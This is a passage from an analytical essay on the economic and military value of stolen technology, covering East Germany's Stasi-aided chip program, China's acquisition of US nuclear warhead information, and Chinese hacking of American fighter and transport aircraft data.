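The Stasi's estimates of the benefits vary widely. Horst Vogel, who ran its technology espionage for many years, put them at about 300 million East German marks in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion at the end of the 1980s. An internal estimate that Macrakis found put the saving in research spending at only 75 million marks. These estimates measure different things, and both came from an agency that had an incentive to report high numbers. Vogel's higher figure was still below the economists' estimate of about 7.3 billion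 West German marks for 1988 in the June 2017 draft.

### The one-megabit chip

The absorption cost was especially high in microelectronics. East German machine builders were losing export sales because their electronics were out of date, and the government invested about 14 billion marks in a chip industry. A Western embargo covered most of what the industry needed, so buyers paid smugglers 30 to 80% above the normal price. Shipments could also be lost in transit. In 1984 a camper van carrying 15,855 smuggled chips caught fire in Erfurt, and nearly half of the chips burned.

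The buyers' greatest success was a secret deal with Toshiba in 1985. For 25 million West German marks, the Japanese company supplied equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips. Two years later, caught up in a scandal over sales to the Soviet Union, Toshiba offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. They destroyed copies in front of Toshiba's representatives and kept the originals.

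East Germany had a full set of designs and paid help from the maker, which put it in a better position than most countries that stole technology. But its factories struggled to build sterile production rooms, and shortages kept interrupting their work. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while the Western European price was equivalent to 18 to 54 marks. The government sold the chips to its own factories for 17 marks each to get the factories to use them.

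The next goal was a one-megabit chip, with four times the capacity of its predecessor. The Politburo approved its development on February 11, 1986, according to the German weekly Jungle World. That November, Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for samples of a Western one-megabit chip and documents about it. The company was used to such help and had a Stasi branch office on its premises.

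The material for Biermann came late. In a passage that Glitz and Meyersson quote, Macrakis uses the Stasi's register to trace several deliveries. One source supplied information on manufacturing in May 1988, a memory chip arrived in June, and a source code-named "Joker" delivered the technology for the one-megabit chip on September 3. Nine days later, officials presented the finished East German chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. Joker's papers could have helped with later production, but they could hardly have helped make that chip.

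The engineers had Siemens and Toshiba chip layouts from earlier thefts and purchases. They soon found that these did not fit East German equipment, Jungle World reports, so they drew their own. Carl Zeiss Jena and a Dresden company built many of the production machines, including electron-beam writers and ion etchers. The engineers still had a proven target in Western chips, and experience with the previous generation from the Toshiba deal. The copied material probably saved them some time, but no one seems to have estimated how much.

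East Germany had working samples of a one-megabit chip by September 1988. Shortly before the ceremony, employees swapped the original chip for a similar one, according to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalog entry from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum. East Germany never mass-produced the one-megabit chip. The DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* says that each one would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's, which had been in mass production for two years. In July 1989 IBM was starting to make four-megabit chips at a plant in West Germany (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

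The delays were longer for processors. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors seven and a half years after the United States introduced them. It made its first 32-bit microprocessor only in 1989, using information stolen from Intel. As in the Soviet Union, stolen designs did not provide production skills, and factories had to master one generation of chips before they could make the next.

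### Why good espionage did not produce a good industry

Macrakis argues that the Stasi was good at collecting technology but that the effort "faltered" at integrating it into the economy. She blames the weak economy, but also the spies, who she says became so absorbed in running agents and catching enemy ones that they lost sight of what the technology was for. The leadership, in her view, overestimated what stolen technology could do. She points to Japan as far better at turning secrets into products.

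She also argues that secrecy and good science conflict. An engineer who received a stolen document could not ask its author about a missing step, and often could not discuss it freely with colleagues elsewhere. As more money went into stealing technology, less went into developing it at home. The fall in patent applications fits this last point, although the economists considered the espionage program a success.

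Glitz and Meyersson's results are compatible with Macrakis's. Glitz and Meyersson compared East Germany with how it would have done without spies, while Macrakis compared its achievements with its goals, which in computing meant becoming a world leader. In electronics, espionage slowed the growth of West Germany's productivity lead but didn't stop it. In the June 2017 draft, West German electronics firms were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 ratio would have been about 6.6.

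The study also covers many products, such as polyester fibers, for which being a few years behind mattered less than it did for memory chips. A fiber plant with a slightly outdated process still makes useful cloth, while a memory chip that arrives two years late competes with a cheap Western product that is about to become obsolete. Espionage on polyester fibers rose and fell with East German output of them, according to the American Economic Association.

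A high return on stolen documents does not mean that the chip program was a good investment. The regression estimates what the information added to the industries that received it, but not what the 14 billion marks would have earned in industries closer to the Western level, where each stolen item was worth more.

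## US warhead data and China's nuclear weapons, late 1970s–2000s

China obtained secrets about American nuclear warheads between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, but no public record lists what it received and when, the way the Stasi's register does for East German spies. Much of what American investigators know comes from a single Chinese document that reached the CIA in 1995. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that the secrets had saved China "years of effort". American intelligence agencies said only that spying had "probably accelerated" China's nuclear weapons program.

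### What China already had

China began its nuclear weapons program in 1955 and had Soviet help until 1959. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a two-stage hydrogen bomb little more than two years later. In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, the physicist Garwin called this remarkable progress. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Chinese scientists built their first hydrogen bomb without foreign help.

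China's warheads were very heavy. Its only missiles that could reach the United States were about 20 liquid-fueled DF-5s at fixed sites, which an enemy might destroy before launch. Chinese planners wanted missiles small enough for trucks and submarines, and those missiles needed much smaller warheads.

Chinese scientists began working on smaller warheads in the mid-1970s, according to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a history based largely on their memoirs and biographies. In the late 1970s the leadership also ordered a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast damage. Some of the scientists objected that this would delay the smaller warheads. The scientists then combined the two projects, which shared some principles, and a test in December 1984 confirmed those principles for both.

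Accounts differ on how much the Cultural Revolution, Mao's political purge of 1966–76, harmed China's nuclear weapons program. A Stanford University critique of the Cox Report says the program was largely shielded, but Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that officials persecuted about 90% of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians between 1969 and 1971. If Zhao is right, China was the kind of follower that should gain most from stolen information, because it had capable designers but had lost time and people.

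### What China obtained

John Spratt, a Democratic member of the Cox Committee, gave the most careful public list of the losses in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. He presented it as the intelligence community's best estimate.

| When | What China obtained |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1970s | Design information on the W70, a warhead with a neutron-bomb version |
| 1984–88 | Design information on the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles, and on the shell that protects it as it re-enters the atmosphere |
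| 1984–88 | Classified facts, but not designs, about four other warheads |

The evidence on the W88 came mainly from a "walk-in", a person who approached the CIA in 1995 and offered it secret Chinese papers. One of them, dated 1988, described several American warheads. According to Cirincione's *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (1999), most of the facts in it were easy to find in public sources, but one measurement of the W88 was not. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, and nobody has established why China would reveal its own spying. American analysts still concluded that the paper contained real design information. It is good evidence that China knew some classified facts by 1988, but it does not show what Chinese engineers did with them.

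Investigators never established who had leaked the W88 information. They first focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons computer codes to an unclassified system. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, but he pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized to him, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China* (Kan 2006). A physicist named Peter Lee admitted telling Chinese scientists in 1985 about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions, work that the government declassified in 1993. By late 2000 the FBI had shifted its attention to the Defense Department and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained more missile secrets than warhead secrets.

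Another claim, that China obtained more neutron-bomb data in the mid-1990s, depended on one piece of intelligence of unknown reliability, according to Spratt.

### The Cox Committee's "years of effort"

The House of Representatives created the committee in June 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Its staff learned of the W88 case in mid-October, and the committee finished its classified report on January 3, 1999. Spratt complained that the committee had no time for an independent investigation and that the few witnesses lacked the technical background to judge what the information was worth. Cirincione, an arms-control specialist, counted only three witnesses on the subject. All nine members approved the report anyway, and the public version appeared that May.

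The Cox Committee judged that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources". The stolen information described working designs that China was able to develop and test, and it kept Chinese scientists from making mistakes and pursuing dead ends. The committee also argued that China could not have developed advanced warheads alone, because it had conducted only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and 210 for France.

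The number of tests is weak evidence of how much espionage helped China. The United States tested many kinds of weapon over decades, often before anyone knew which ideas would work. A follower that wants two or three new warheads needs far fewer tests. China's scientists had already shown how quickly they could progress when they developed their first hydrogen bomb.

The committee did not say how many years China had saved. It acknowledged that any assessment was complicated "because so much is unknown", including how good China's own designers were. Without knowing that, nobody can say when they would have finished on their own. "Years of effort" may also mean the designers' labor rather than an earlier finishing date.

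### What the intelligence agencies concluded

The committee had asked for a formal damage assessment in its classified report. Seven intelligence agencies produced one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets*, and released a summary on April 21, 1999, which is reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. The analysts agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They thought the information had helped Chinese scientists focus on promising approaches and avoid poorer ones.

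But the analysts could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying. Chinese scientists had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents and their own research. The analysts did not know whether China had any blueprints, and thought its designers had more likely used American information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. They also saw no sign that the spying had yet led China to deploy a new nuclear weapon.

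The Clinton administration favored closer relations with China and so had reasons to prefer a mild verdict, but a panel of outside experts reviewed the classified assessment and agreed with it. The panel included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and John Foster, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

The panel also warned, in the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, that each loss of secrets would matter more if the United States did less research. Other countries had obtained American secrets for decades, but American research had generally kept the United States ahead of them. The United States had also stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which froze the performance of its warheads, according to *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*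 (Schneider, 2026). The W88 was still the newest American warhead in 2006, so information about it went out of date very slowly. IBM, by contrast, had moved on to new computers while Soviet engineers were still copying the old ones.

### The Stanford critique

*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, December 1999) is the most detailed rebuttal of the committee's nuclear claims. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the nuclear chapter, pointed out that the committee had given no evidence for its claim about "years of effort" and that the intelligence agencies had not confirmed it. Nobody had traced any Chinese weapon to American secrets. China had tested a warhead that possibly used principles similar to the W88's, but experts believed it was larger and not remotely a copy.

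Panofsky thought it extremely improbable that any country could copy a warhead from partial information without drawings. He said China might use the basic ideas to improve its own designs but would still have to develop and test the result. Spratt noted that the W88 had several thousand parts. Even the United States had trouble remaking Fogbank, a material it had once produced.

Garwin doubted that China would want to copy the W88. American designers had made it fit a slender shell for accuracy, which matters for destroying missile silos, but China only needed to be able to hit cities in retaliation. A copy would also have required advances in electronics and other supporting equipment, which Garwin suspected were harder for China than the nuclear parts.

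These are strong arguments against the idea that China could copy the W88, but the committee mostly made a weaker claim. It said that an exact replica would pose considerable technical challenges, and it expected China to use elements of American designs in its own warheads. Panofsky and the intelligence analysts also thought this was possible. They disagreed with the committee mainly about how much those elements had helped.

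The critics also had interests in the dispute. Several had worked at or advised the weapons laboratories that the committee accused of poor security, and Panofsky, Garwin and Spratt all saw the case as a reason to support a treaty banning nuclear tests. Their technical points do not depend on these interests, but supporting a test ban may have made them more willing to believe that China could do little without more tests.

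### What it is worth to know that a design works

To make a warhead smaller, designers choose an approach, calculate how the device should behave and then explode one to check their calculations. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work in China, compared the process to approaching a precipice, since a design that goes slightly too far may fail completely. If designers know that someone else's warhead of a certain size works, they know that the same approach can work at least down to that size. This can spare them some failed tests, even if they have no drawings.

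Garwin could describe the W88's outer dimensions and explosive power from unclassified sources, so Chinese scientists did not need a spy to learn that such a compact warhead was possible. Espionage mainly added hints about which approach the Americans had taken.

China conducted 11 nuclear tests between 1990 and July 1996, or about one every seven months. If such a hint helped designers avoid an approach that would have failed after two or three tests, it could have saved them between one and two years, assuming that testing was what held up the warhead. This rough estimate only illustrates the scale, because nobody has shown that the stolen information prevented even one failure.

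Failed tests became more damaging as a test ban approached. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, a leading weapons scientist who was dying of cancer, wrote a report with two colleagues to China's leaders. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon agree to ban tests, and that China had to test faster to finish its smaller warheads in time. The leaders approved and funded the plan. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), China also sped up its testing during the ban negotiations in the mid-1990s. It held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September.

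When testing has a fixed deadline, stolen information can do more than save time. If Chinese designers had wasted three tests in 1995, they could not have finished two years later, because testing would have ended. They would have had to use an older warhead. If the committee's argument about the 45 tests is correct, China could not have developed its advanced warheads before the ban without spying, and the ban would have kept it from finishing them a few years later.

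But stolen hints could not replace the final tests. Garwin thought even American designers would have little confidence in a new type of modern warhead until they had tested it at full power. Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos when it developed the W88, wrote that no country would stockpile a weapon based on another country's computer codes.

### Did the warhead or the missile set the date?

The DF-31, a truck-mobile missile, was the first new long-range missile that the committee expected to carry a smaller warhead. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), the historian and physicist Hui Zhang reconstructed the purpose of each Chinese nuclear test from Chinese-language sources. According to Schneider, Zhang found that China tested the DF-31's warhead in 1992.

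| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1970s | China obtains W70 information and begins work on a neutron bomb |
| December 1984 | A test confirms the principles of the smaller warheads and the neutron bomb |
| 1984–88 | China obtains W88 information |
| September 1988 | China tests a neutron bomb design |
| 1992 | China tests the DF-31's warhead |
| July 1996 | China conducts its last announced test |
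| 1999 | The DF-31 makes its first test flight |
| About 2006 | The DF-31 enters service |

The W88 information probably came too late to explain the breakthrough of 1984, but it could have influenced a 1989 Chinese plan for a new type of warhead and the tests that followed. The W70 information arrived earlier. Panofsky called its loss essentially irrelevant because China never deployed a neutron bomb, but Ray's history suggests the information might have helped with the small warheads too, since Chinese scientists were using the same principles for both kinds of weapon.

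However, the missile's development, rather than the warhead's, seems to have determined when China could deploy the DF-31. China tested the warhead seven years before the missile first flew and about 14 years before it entered service, which left scientists plenty of time to turn the tested device into a reliable weapon. If, without stolen information, they had tested it two years later, in 1994, the test would still have come five years before the missile's first flight, and China would have deployed the DF-31 at about the same time.

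A delay of more than four years would have pushed the first warhead's development past the end of testing. China might then have put an older, heavier warhead on the DF-31, reducing its range. A shorter delay could also have done harm by using up tests China needed for other work. Schneider, citing Zhang, reports that the scientists developed a second, smaller warhead between 1992 and 1996 for the DF-41, a larger missile that China first paraded in 2019. If espionage saved them a year or two on the first warhead, the main benefit may have been finishing the second before testing ended.

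Low spending and government policy also slowed the missiles. Zhao writes that under Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, the government did not spend enough to ensure that even the DF-5 could reliably reach the American mainland. In 1985 Deng told the armed forces to be patient. The intelligence analysts noted that China had long been able to put several warheads on each DF-5 but had not done so. Stolen warhead designs could do little to speed up a force that the leadership was in no hurry to build. If China did obtain more missile secrets than warhead secrets, the missile secrets may have done more to bring the new weapons into service, since China was waiting for missiles.

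### Which account has held up

Later research supports the Cox Committee's view of how advanced China's warheads were. Zhang concludes that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than many analysts had thought. According to Zhang, China had also finished the tests it needed for a new generation of warheads before it promised not to test, as the committee had suspected. That promise had led Panofsky to doubt that China would deploy such warheads.

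The intelligence agencies' cautious assessment of how much espionage helped China has held up best. According to Schneider, Zhang largely denies that China gained much from spying. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who has argued for new American tests, disagrees. He suggests that the two warheads of the 1990s could be versions of the W76 and the W88 adapted to Chinese needs. His main evidence is that their performance is similar. But designers in any country who want a small, powerful warhead face the same physics, and the approximate performance of the American warheads was public by the 1980s. As with the Tu-144 and Concorde, similar results are poor evidence of copying unless the details also match.

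The Chinese sources have a different weakness. Ray points out that most of the scientists' biographies appeared soon after the Cox Report, and that all of them stress self-reliance and mention no foreign designs. The biographers had strong reasons to leave out stolen material, and many of the scientists may never have known where a useful hint came from, as happened in the Soviet atomic program. The biographies are therefore more reliable on what China tested and when than on where the ideas came from.

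No public estimate of how many years China saved is well founded. The committee gave no number, the intelligence agencies said they could not separate the effect of spying from that of other sources, and later historians have not resolved the question. There is no sound estimate of the money saved either, since Ray found no reliable figures even for China's nuclear weapons budget. A credible estimate would need Chinese laboratory records from the 1980s showing what the designers were planning before the American information arrived and what they changed afterward.

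## Stolen fighter-jet data and China's stealth aircraft, 2007–2026

No public record shows what China's warhead designers received or how they used it, but the theft of American aircraft data is better documented. The FBI obtained e-mails from 2008 to 2014 in which a Chinese businessman and two Chinese military officers discussed which files to steal from American defense contractors and what the files were worth. In 2017 China commissioned the J-20, its first stealth fighter, whose shape and coatings make it hard for radar to detect. It is still disputed whether the thefts brought that date forward by much.

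### What the hackers took

The first reports of stolen data concerned the F-35, a stealth fighter and the Pentagon's most expensive program. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of F-35 data, according to *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009). The intruders had been inside contractors' networks since at least 2007, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. They took design and electronics data, but Internet News' *Cyberspies Breach U.S. Fighter Data* (2009) reported that they could not reach the most sensitive material, which was on isolated computers.

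The Su Bin case shows how such a theft worked. Su lived in Canada and ran a small company dealing in aircraft cable harnesses. One of the officers broke into contractors' networks and e-mailed Su lists of the files he found. Su marked the ones to take, the officer stole them, and Su translated some into Chinese, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*. Su highlighted 146 files or folders in a 1,467-page list of files on the C-17, a large American military transport. The group addressed reports on its work to Chinese military intelligence. Su pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

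Prosecutors described some of the files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

| Aircraft | What the thieves took | Evidence of its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-35 | A flight test plan, which Su e-mailed in a partly translated version in May 2012 | The original took 59,959 hours of work |
| F-22, an older stealth fighter | Photographs of slides about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the aircraft | The engineer who wrote the slides said they would let someone reverse-engineer much of the launcher |
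| C-17 | Manuals and many other technical files | Seven manuals cost $1.5–1.9 million to write |

The Register (2016) reported that the group stole data on 32 American projects in all. Kidwell, the historian of the US Air Force's investigators, counts more than 630,000 stolen C-17 files in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, but the prosecutors put the number at 85,000. Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified* quotes a document that described 630,000 files in 85,000 folders, so the prosecutors may have counted folders as files.

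### What the thieves and the victims thought it was worth

In a 2011 e-mail quoted in *The Shadow War* (Sciutto, 2019), the thieves wrote that the material would let China "rapidly catch up with US levels" and stand on "the giant's shoulders". A report that Su edited that November described data on a secret "Project A" as having "extremely vital significance" for speeding up China's own version. The group had reason to exaggerate, because the report also included a request for support to obtain more data, and Su hoped to sell what the group stole. Neither document gave the number of years China would save.

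The prosecutors also had an interest in a high figure, because a loss above $1.5 million called for a longer sentence. They multiplied the hours needed to write the seven C-17 manuals by $200 an hour. An expert for the defense, who had not seen the manuals, estimated about $742,000. Both figures estimate what the manuals cost the Americans to write, not what China saved. In their own document, the thieves put the cost of researching and developing the C-17 at $3.4 billion. China could not have saved nearly that much, because it still had to develop its own transport.

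The F-35 test plan was also a small part of the F-35 program. Its 59,959 hours are about 30 years of one person's work, but the program employed more than 6,000 engineers, who could have worked that many hours in little more than a day. The plan may have been worth more than those hours, because it listed every component test and the number of aircraft and flights needed, which showed a less experienced team what to check. The team still had to build the aircraft and fly the tests.

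American officials believed the thefts saved China time, but did not say how much. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisitions chief, told a Senate hearing that thieves were taking unclassified F-35 data and that this reduced "the costs and lead time of our adversaries", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013). East Idaho News' *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a 'Major Problem'* (2013) reported that he was less worried that the data would expose a specific weakness in the F-35. Kidwell, whose agency had led the Pentagon's side of the investigation, writes that the C-17 files let China reverse-engineer many components, saving "much time and money", but she gives no figure or example.

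### Three Chinese aircraft and their American counterparts

China has built an aircraft comparable to each of the three that Su's group targeted.

| Aircraft | Program began | First flight | Entered service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-22 | Mid-1980s | 1997 (earlier prototype 1990) | 2005 |
| J-20 | Late 1990s | 2011 | 2017 |
| F-35 | 2001 | 2006 | 2015 |
| J-31, redesigned as the J-35 | Not public | 2012 (J-35 in 2021) | About 2025 |
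| C-17 | 1981 | 1991 | 1995 |
| Y-20 | About 2007 | 2013 | 2016 |

As with the Tu-144, how much the stolen data helped depends largely on when it arrived. The J-20 first flew in January 2011. An officer sent Su the F-22 slides in April 2010, probably too late to change the first aircraft, though the slides could have helped with later versions of its weapons bay. F-35 data stolen in 2007 might have arrived in time.

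The J-31, a smaller fighter that looks like a twin-engined F-35, was better timed to benefit from the stolen data. It first flew in October 2012, more than three years after the reported theft of several terabytes of F-35 data. But its successor, the J-35, entered service about 13 years after that flight, whereas the F-35 entered service nine years after its own first flight. One reason is that the Chinese armed forces were slow to order the J-31, and that delay used up much of any time the data had saved in design.

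The Y-20 is the best candidate for a large saving. It took about nine years to go from program start to service, compared with 14 for the C-17. The thieves got into Boeing's network by January 2010, three years before the Y-20 first flew. Its designers had probably chosen the general layout by 2010, but they would still have been working on parts and wiring, and they would need maintenance manuals later. The stolen files included details needed to make C-17 components. AINonline's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports that people have credited Su's data with making the Y-20 possible. But Business Insider says it is unclear whether China used the data, and that Beijing denies stealing technology for its weapons. It also notes that the Y-20 carries less than the C-17. The Y-20 entered service 21 years after the C-17, so its designers could also have learned a lot from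 published information and aircraft they could buy.

Americans disagree about the results. Military officers told Sciutto that the J-31 and Y-20 were poor copies at best. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, thought the F-35 losses were "a huge problem". Anderson had seen the intelligence on what the thieves took but was not an aircraft specialist, and the officers had a professional interest in their own aircraft being superior.

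### The argument that copying has become harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) used the J-20 to argue that copying no longer provides much of a shortcut to advanced weapons. Its first reason is that weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar visibility.

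They argue that this complexity raises the entry barrier, which is the absorptive capacity that a copier needs before it can begin. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Civilian factories cannot do that today, because military manufacturing uses tools, laboratories and skills that few other industries need. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. (The Soviets later bought suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, which caused the scandal that ended Toshiba's deal with East Germany.)

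Complexity also makes more of the know-how tacit, because engineers find many solutions by trial and error. This knowledge is spread across whole organizations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, but thousands worked on the F-35, so no defector could bring more than a fraction of what they knew. China had access to an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. But the F-117 was so unstable that it could not taxi straight without its flight-control software, which drew on more than 20 years of work. China would have learned more from the wreckage about the aircraft's materials than about that software.

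Gilli and Gilli conclude that a copier must now build most of the industry the leader has, then repeat much of the leader's testing. The F-35's history supports their conclusion about testing. The Pentagon began producing the jet before its first test flight, partly because officials expected computer models to leave few problems for the tests to find. Kendall called this "wishful thinking" at the 2013 U.S. Senate hearing. If the F-35's designers could not predict its faults from their own data, foreign engineers with some of the same data could hardly skip the tests.

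### The Dreadnought comparison

Gilli and Gilli compare China with Imperial Germany to show that copying used to be easier. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, whose speed and heavy guns made every other battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than ten years' experience building warships, and its naval leaders had held back research on turbines and long-range gunnery. It still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German gunners were nearly as accurate as British ones, hitting with 2.3% of their shots compared with 2.45%. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It spent far more than Germany had and had far better access to foreign technology, but after 20 years its J-20 was still inferior to the F-22.

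The comparison shows that a stealth fighter is harder to develop than a battleship was. It is less useful for measuring how much copying saves, because Germany copied so little. Gilli and Gilli themselves write that the German navy had limited access to British technology and ignored much of what it learned. Germany caught up mainly because its steel and chemical industries were already excellent, and its armor was better than Britain's. China could build only Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s when it started its stealth program, so part of the difference in speed may come from how far behind each country was at the start.

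The J-20 is also not a close copy of the F-22. Its designers were solving their own problems rather than following American drawings. Unlike the F-22, it has canards, as the production Tu-144 did. Gilli and Gilli consider the canards poor design because they make the aircraft easier to detect from the front. But canards also add lift and agility, which would have been useful to designers who expected weak engines.

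Gilli and Gilli's cost figures do not measure the saving from copying either. They cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and put China's cost advantage at 14 to 20%, although those prices imply 16 to 30%. More importantly, the price of each aircraft depends on wages, materials and the size of the production run, while stolen designs mainly reduce research and development costs. Gilli and Gilli give no figure for China's research and development costs.

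The time China saved on the J-20 is the difference between how long the program took and how long it would have taken without foreign help. The J-20 took about 20 years from the start of the program to service, so if China would have needed 30 years alone, foreign help of all kinds saved it ten. Gilli and Gilli take the fact that the F-22 also took about 20 years as evidence that China gained little, but that comparison doesn't show how long China would have needed alone.

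Gilli and Gilli also point out that restarting F-22 production in 2017, six years after it stopped, would have cost the United States $10 billion. This resembles the Fogbank case, in which a country struggled to repeat its own work. But $10 billion was only a quarter of what the United States had paid for its 194 aircraft. Having complete plans and some of the original workforce would therefore have saved a lot of money, though restarting production would still have been expensive.

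Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated these claims in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019), which included a reply from Gilli and Gilli. Gilli and Gilli had criticized Michael Horowitz, among other scholars, for treating military hardware as easy to copy. Horowitz had warned that weapons might become more "lootable" as they used more commercial technology. The F-35's 5.6 million lines of specialized code are good evidence against that for fighters, but the warning may be more accurate for small drones, which use many commercial parts.

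*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) objected that Gilli and Gilli said little about the arms trade, and argued that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough. The arms trade mattered a good deal to China, which powered its first J-20s with engines bought from Russia.

### Engines as the test case

Owning a product is not enough to copy it, and China was slow to master fighter engines despite long access to foreign ones. It had access to Rolls-Royce jet engines in the 1970s. In the 1990s it gained a license to build the Su-27, a Russian fighter, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble it and make some of the materials. China also bought Russian engines to study, and from 2010 to 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing its own engines.

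Engineers can learn only a little about how to make an engine by examining a finished one. The gas in a modern fighter engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single metal crystal, with cooling channels inside and a protective coating outside. An engineer can measure a blade and analyze its alloy, but cannot tell from those measurements how fast the factory cooled the metal, or how it found and rejected flawed blades. Some mistakes appear only after hundreds of hours of running, so each correction can take months to test. Gilli and Gilli write that a difference of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole engine.

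In 2004 China broke its license to build Russia's Su-27 and began making its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese engines and without Russian help. At one point the engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27's. Years of licensed assembly had taught Chinese workers to put the aircraft together but not to make a durable engine. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a heavily upgraded Russian version of the Su-27. Gilli and Gilli treat the purchase as a sign that Chinese industry could not make an equivalent, though they acknowledge that China's reasons are unknown.

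China reverse-engineered the J-15 carrier fighter from only a specimen, a Su-33 it had bought from Ukraine. The Su-33 was a Russian design more than 30 years old, so copying it gave China an outdated aircraft. The J-15 had limited thrust, and the Chinese carrier launched it from a ramp instead of a catapult, so it could take off with only half its fuel or only four missiles. It also suffered fatal crashes, and Chinese media called it a "flopping fish".

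Unlike the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29, the J-20's designers did not already have a suitable engine, which made their job harder. They used Russian engines in the prototypes and an older Chinese type in the first aircraft to enter service because the planned engine, which had exploded in a ground test in 2015, was not ready. Three of the four J-20s that flew at China's main air show in 2018 had Russian engines.

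These substitutes let China put the J-20 into service in 2017 without waiting for the planned engine, so any months that stolen data saved on the airframe or electronics might have brought that date forward. But the aircraft was weaker and, unlike the F-22, could not cruise efficiently at supersonic speed. Theft may therefore have helped China get its first stealth fighter sooner but done little to help it match the F-22 sooner.

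### What has changed since 2019

The gap has narrowed faster than Gilli and Gilli's article suggested. China displayed J-20s with Chinese engines at its air show in 2021 and has since fitted such engines to new J-20s as standard. These engines are improved versions of the type that had caused so much trouble in the J-11B. By 2025, outside estimates of the J-20 fleet ranged from about 200 to more than 300. The United States had built fewer than 200 F-22s in all, but it and its allies had also received more than a thousand F-35s.

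In September 2025 the Chinese navy released footage of J-35s and a new version of the J-15 taking off from its newest carrier, the Fujian. The ship's electromagnetic catapults freed the new J-15 from the restrictions that takeoff ramps had imposed on earlier J-15s. In December 2024 observers had photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft, before the United States had publicly shown a comparable one. Chinese designers could not have copied the finished shape from any aircraft in service, though they may have had stolen research on tailless designs.

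The experts whom Gilli and Gilli quoted were too pessimistic about Chinese engines, which they considered one to two generations behind and unlikely to catch up soon. Chinese factories now make reliable engines in large numbers, although the more powerful one intended for the J-20 was still in flight tests in 2023, 18 years after the F-22 entered service. Less is known about stealth and software. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20's stealth partly from its visible shape, and inferred the state of its sensor software from reports of trouble with its flight controls. The number of aircraft and their engines don't show whether China has since closed the gaps in stealth and software.

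China's progress is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's theory that no country could catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, since it followed twenty-five years of heavy spending. They wrote that they were "not claiming that China or other countries are destined to fail". *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) also accepted that theft could provide an advantage. But the theory would have fitted a Chinese failure too, so the J-20's eventual success cannot show how much the thefts contributed.

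### How much was due to theft

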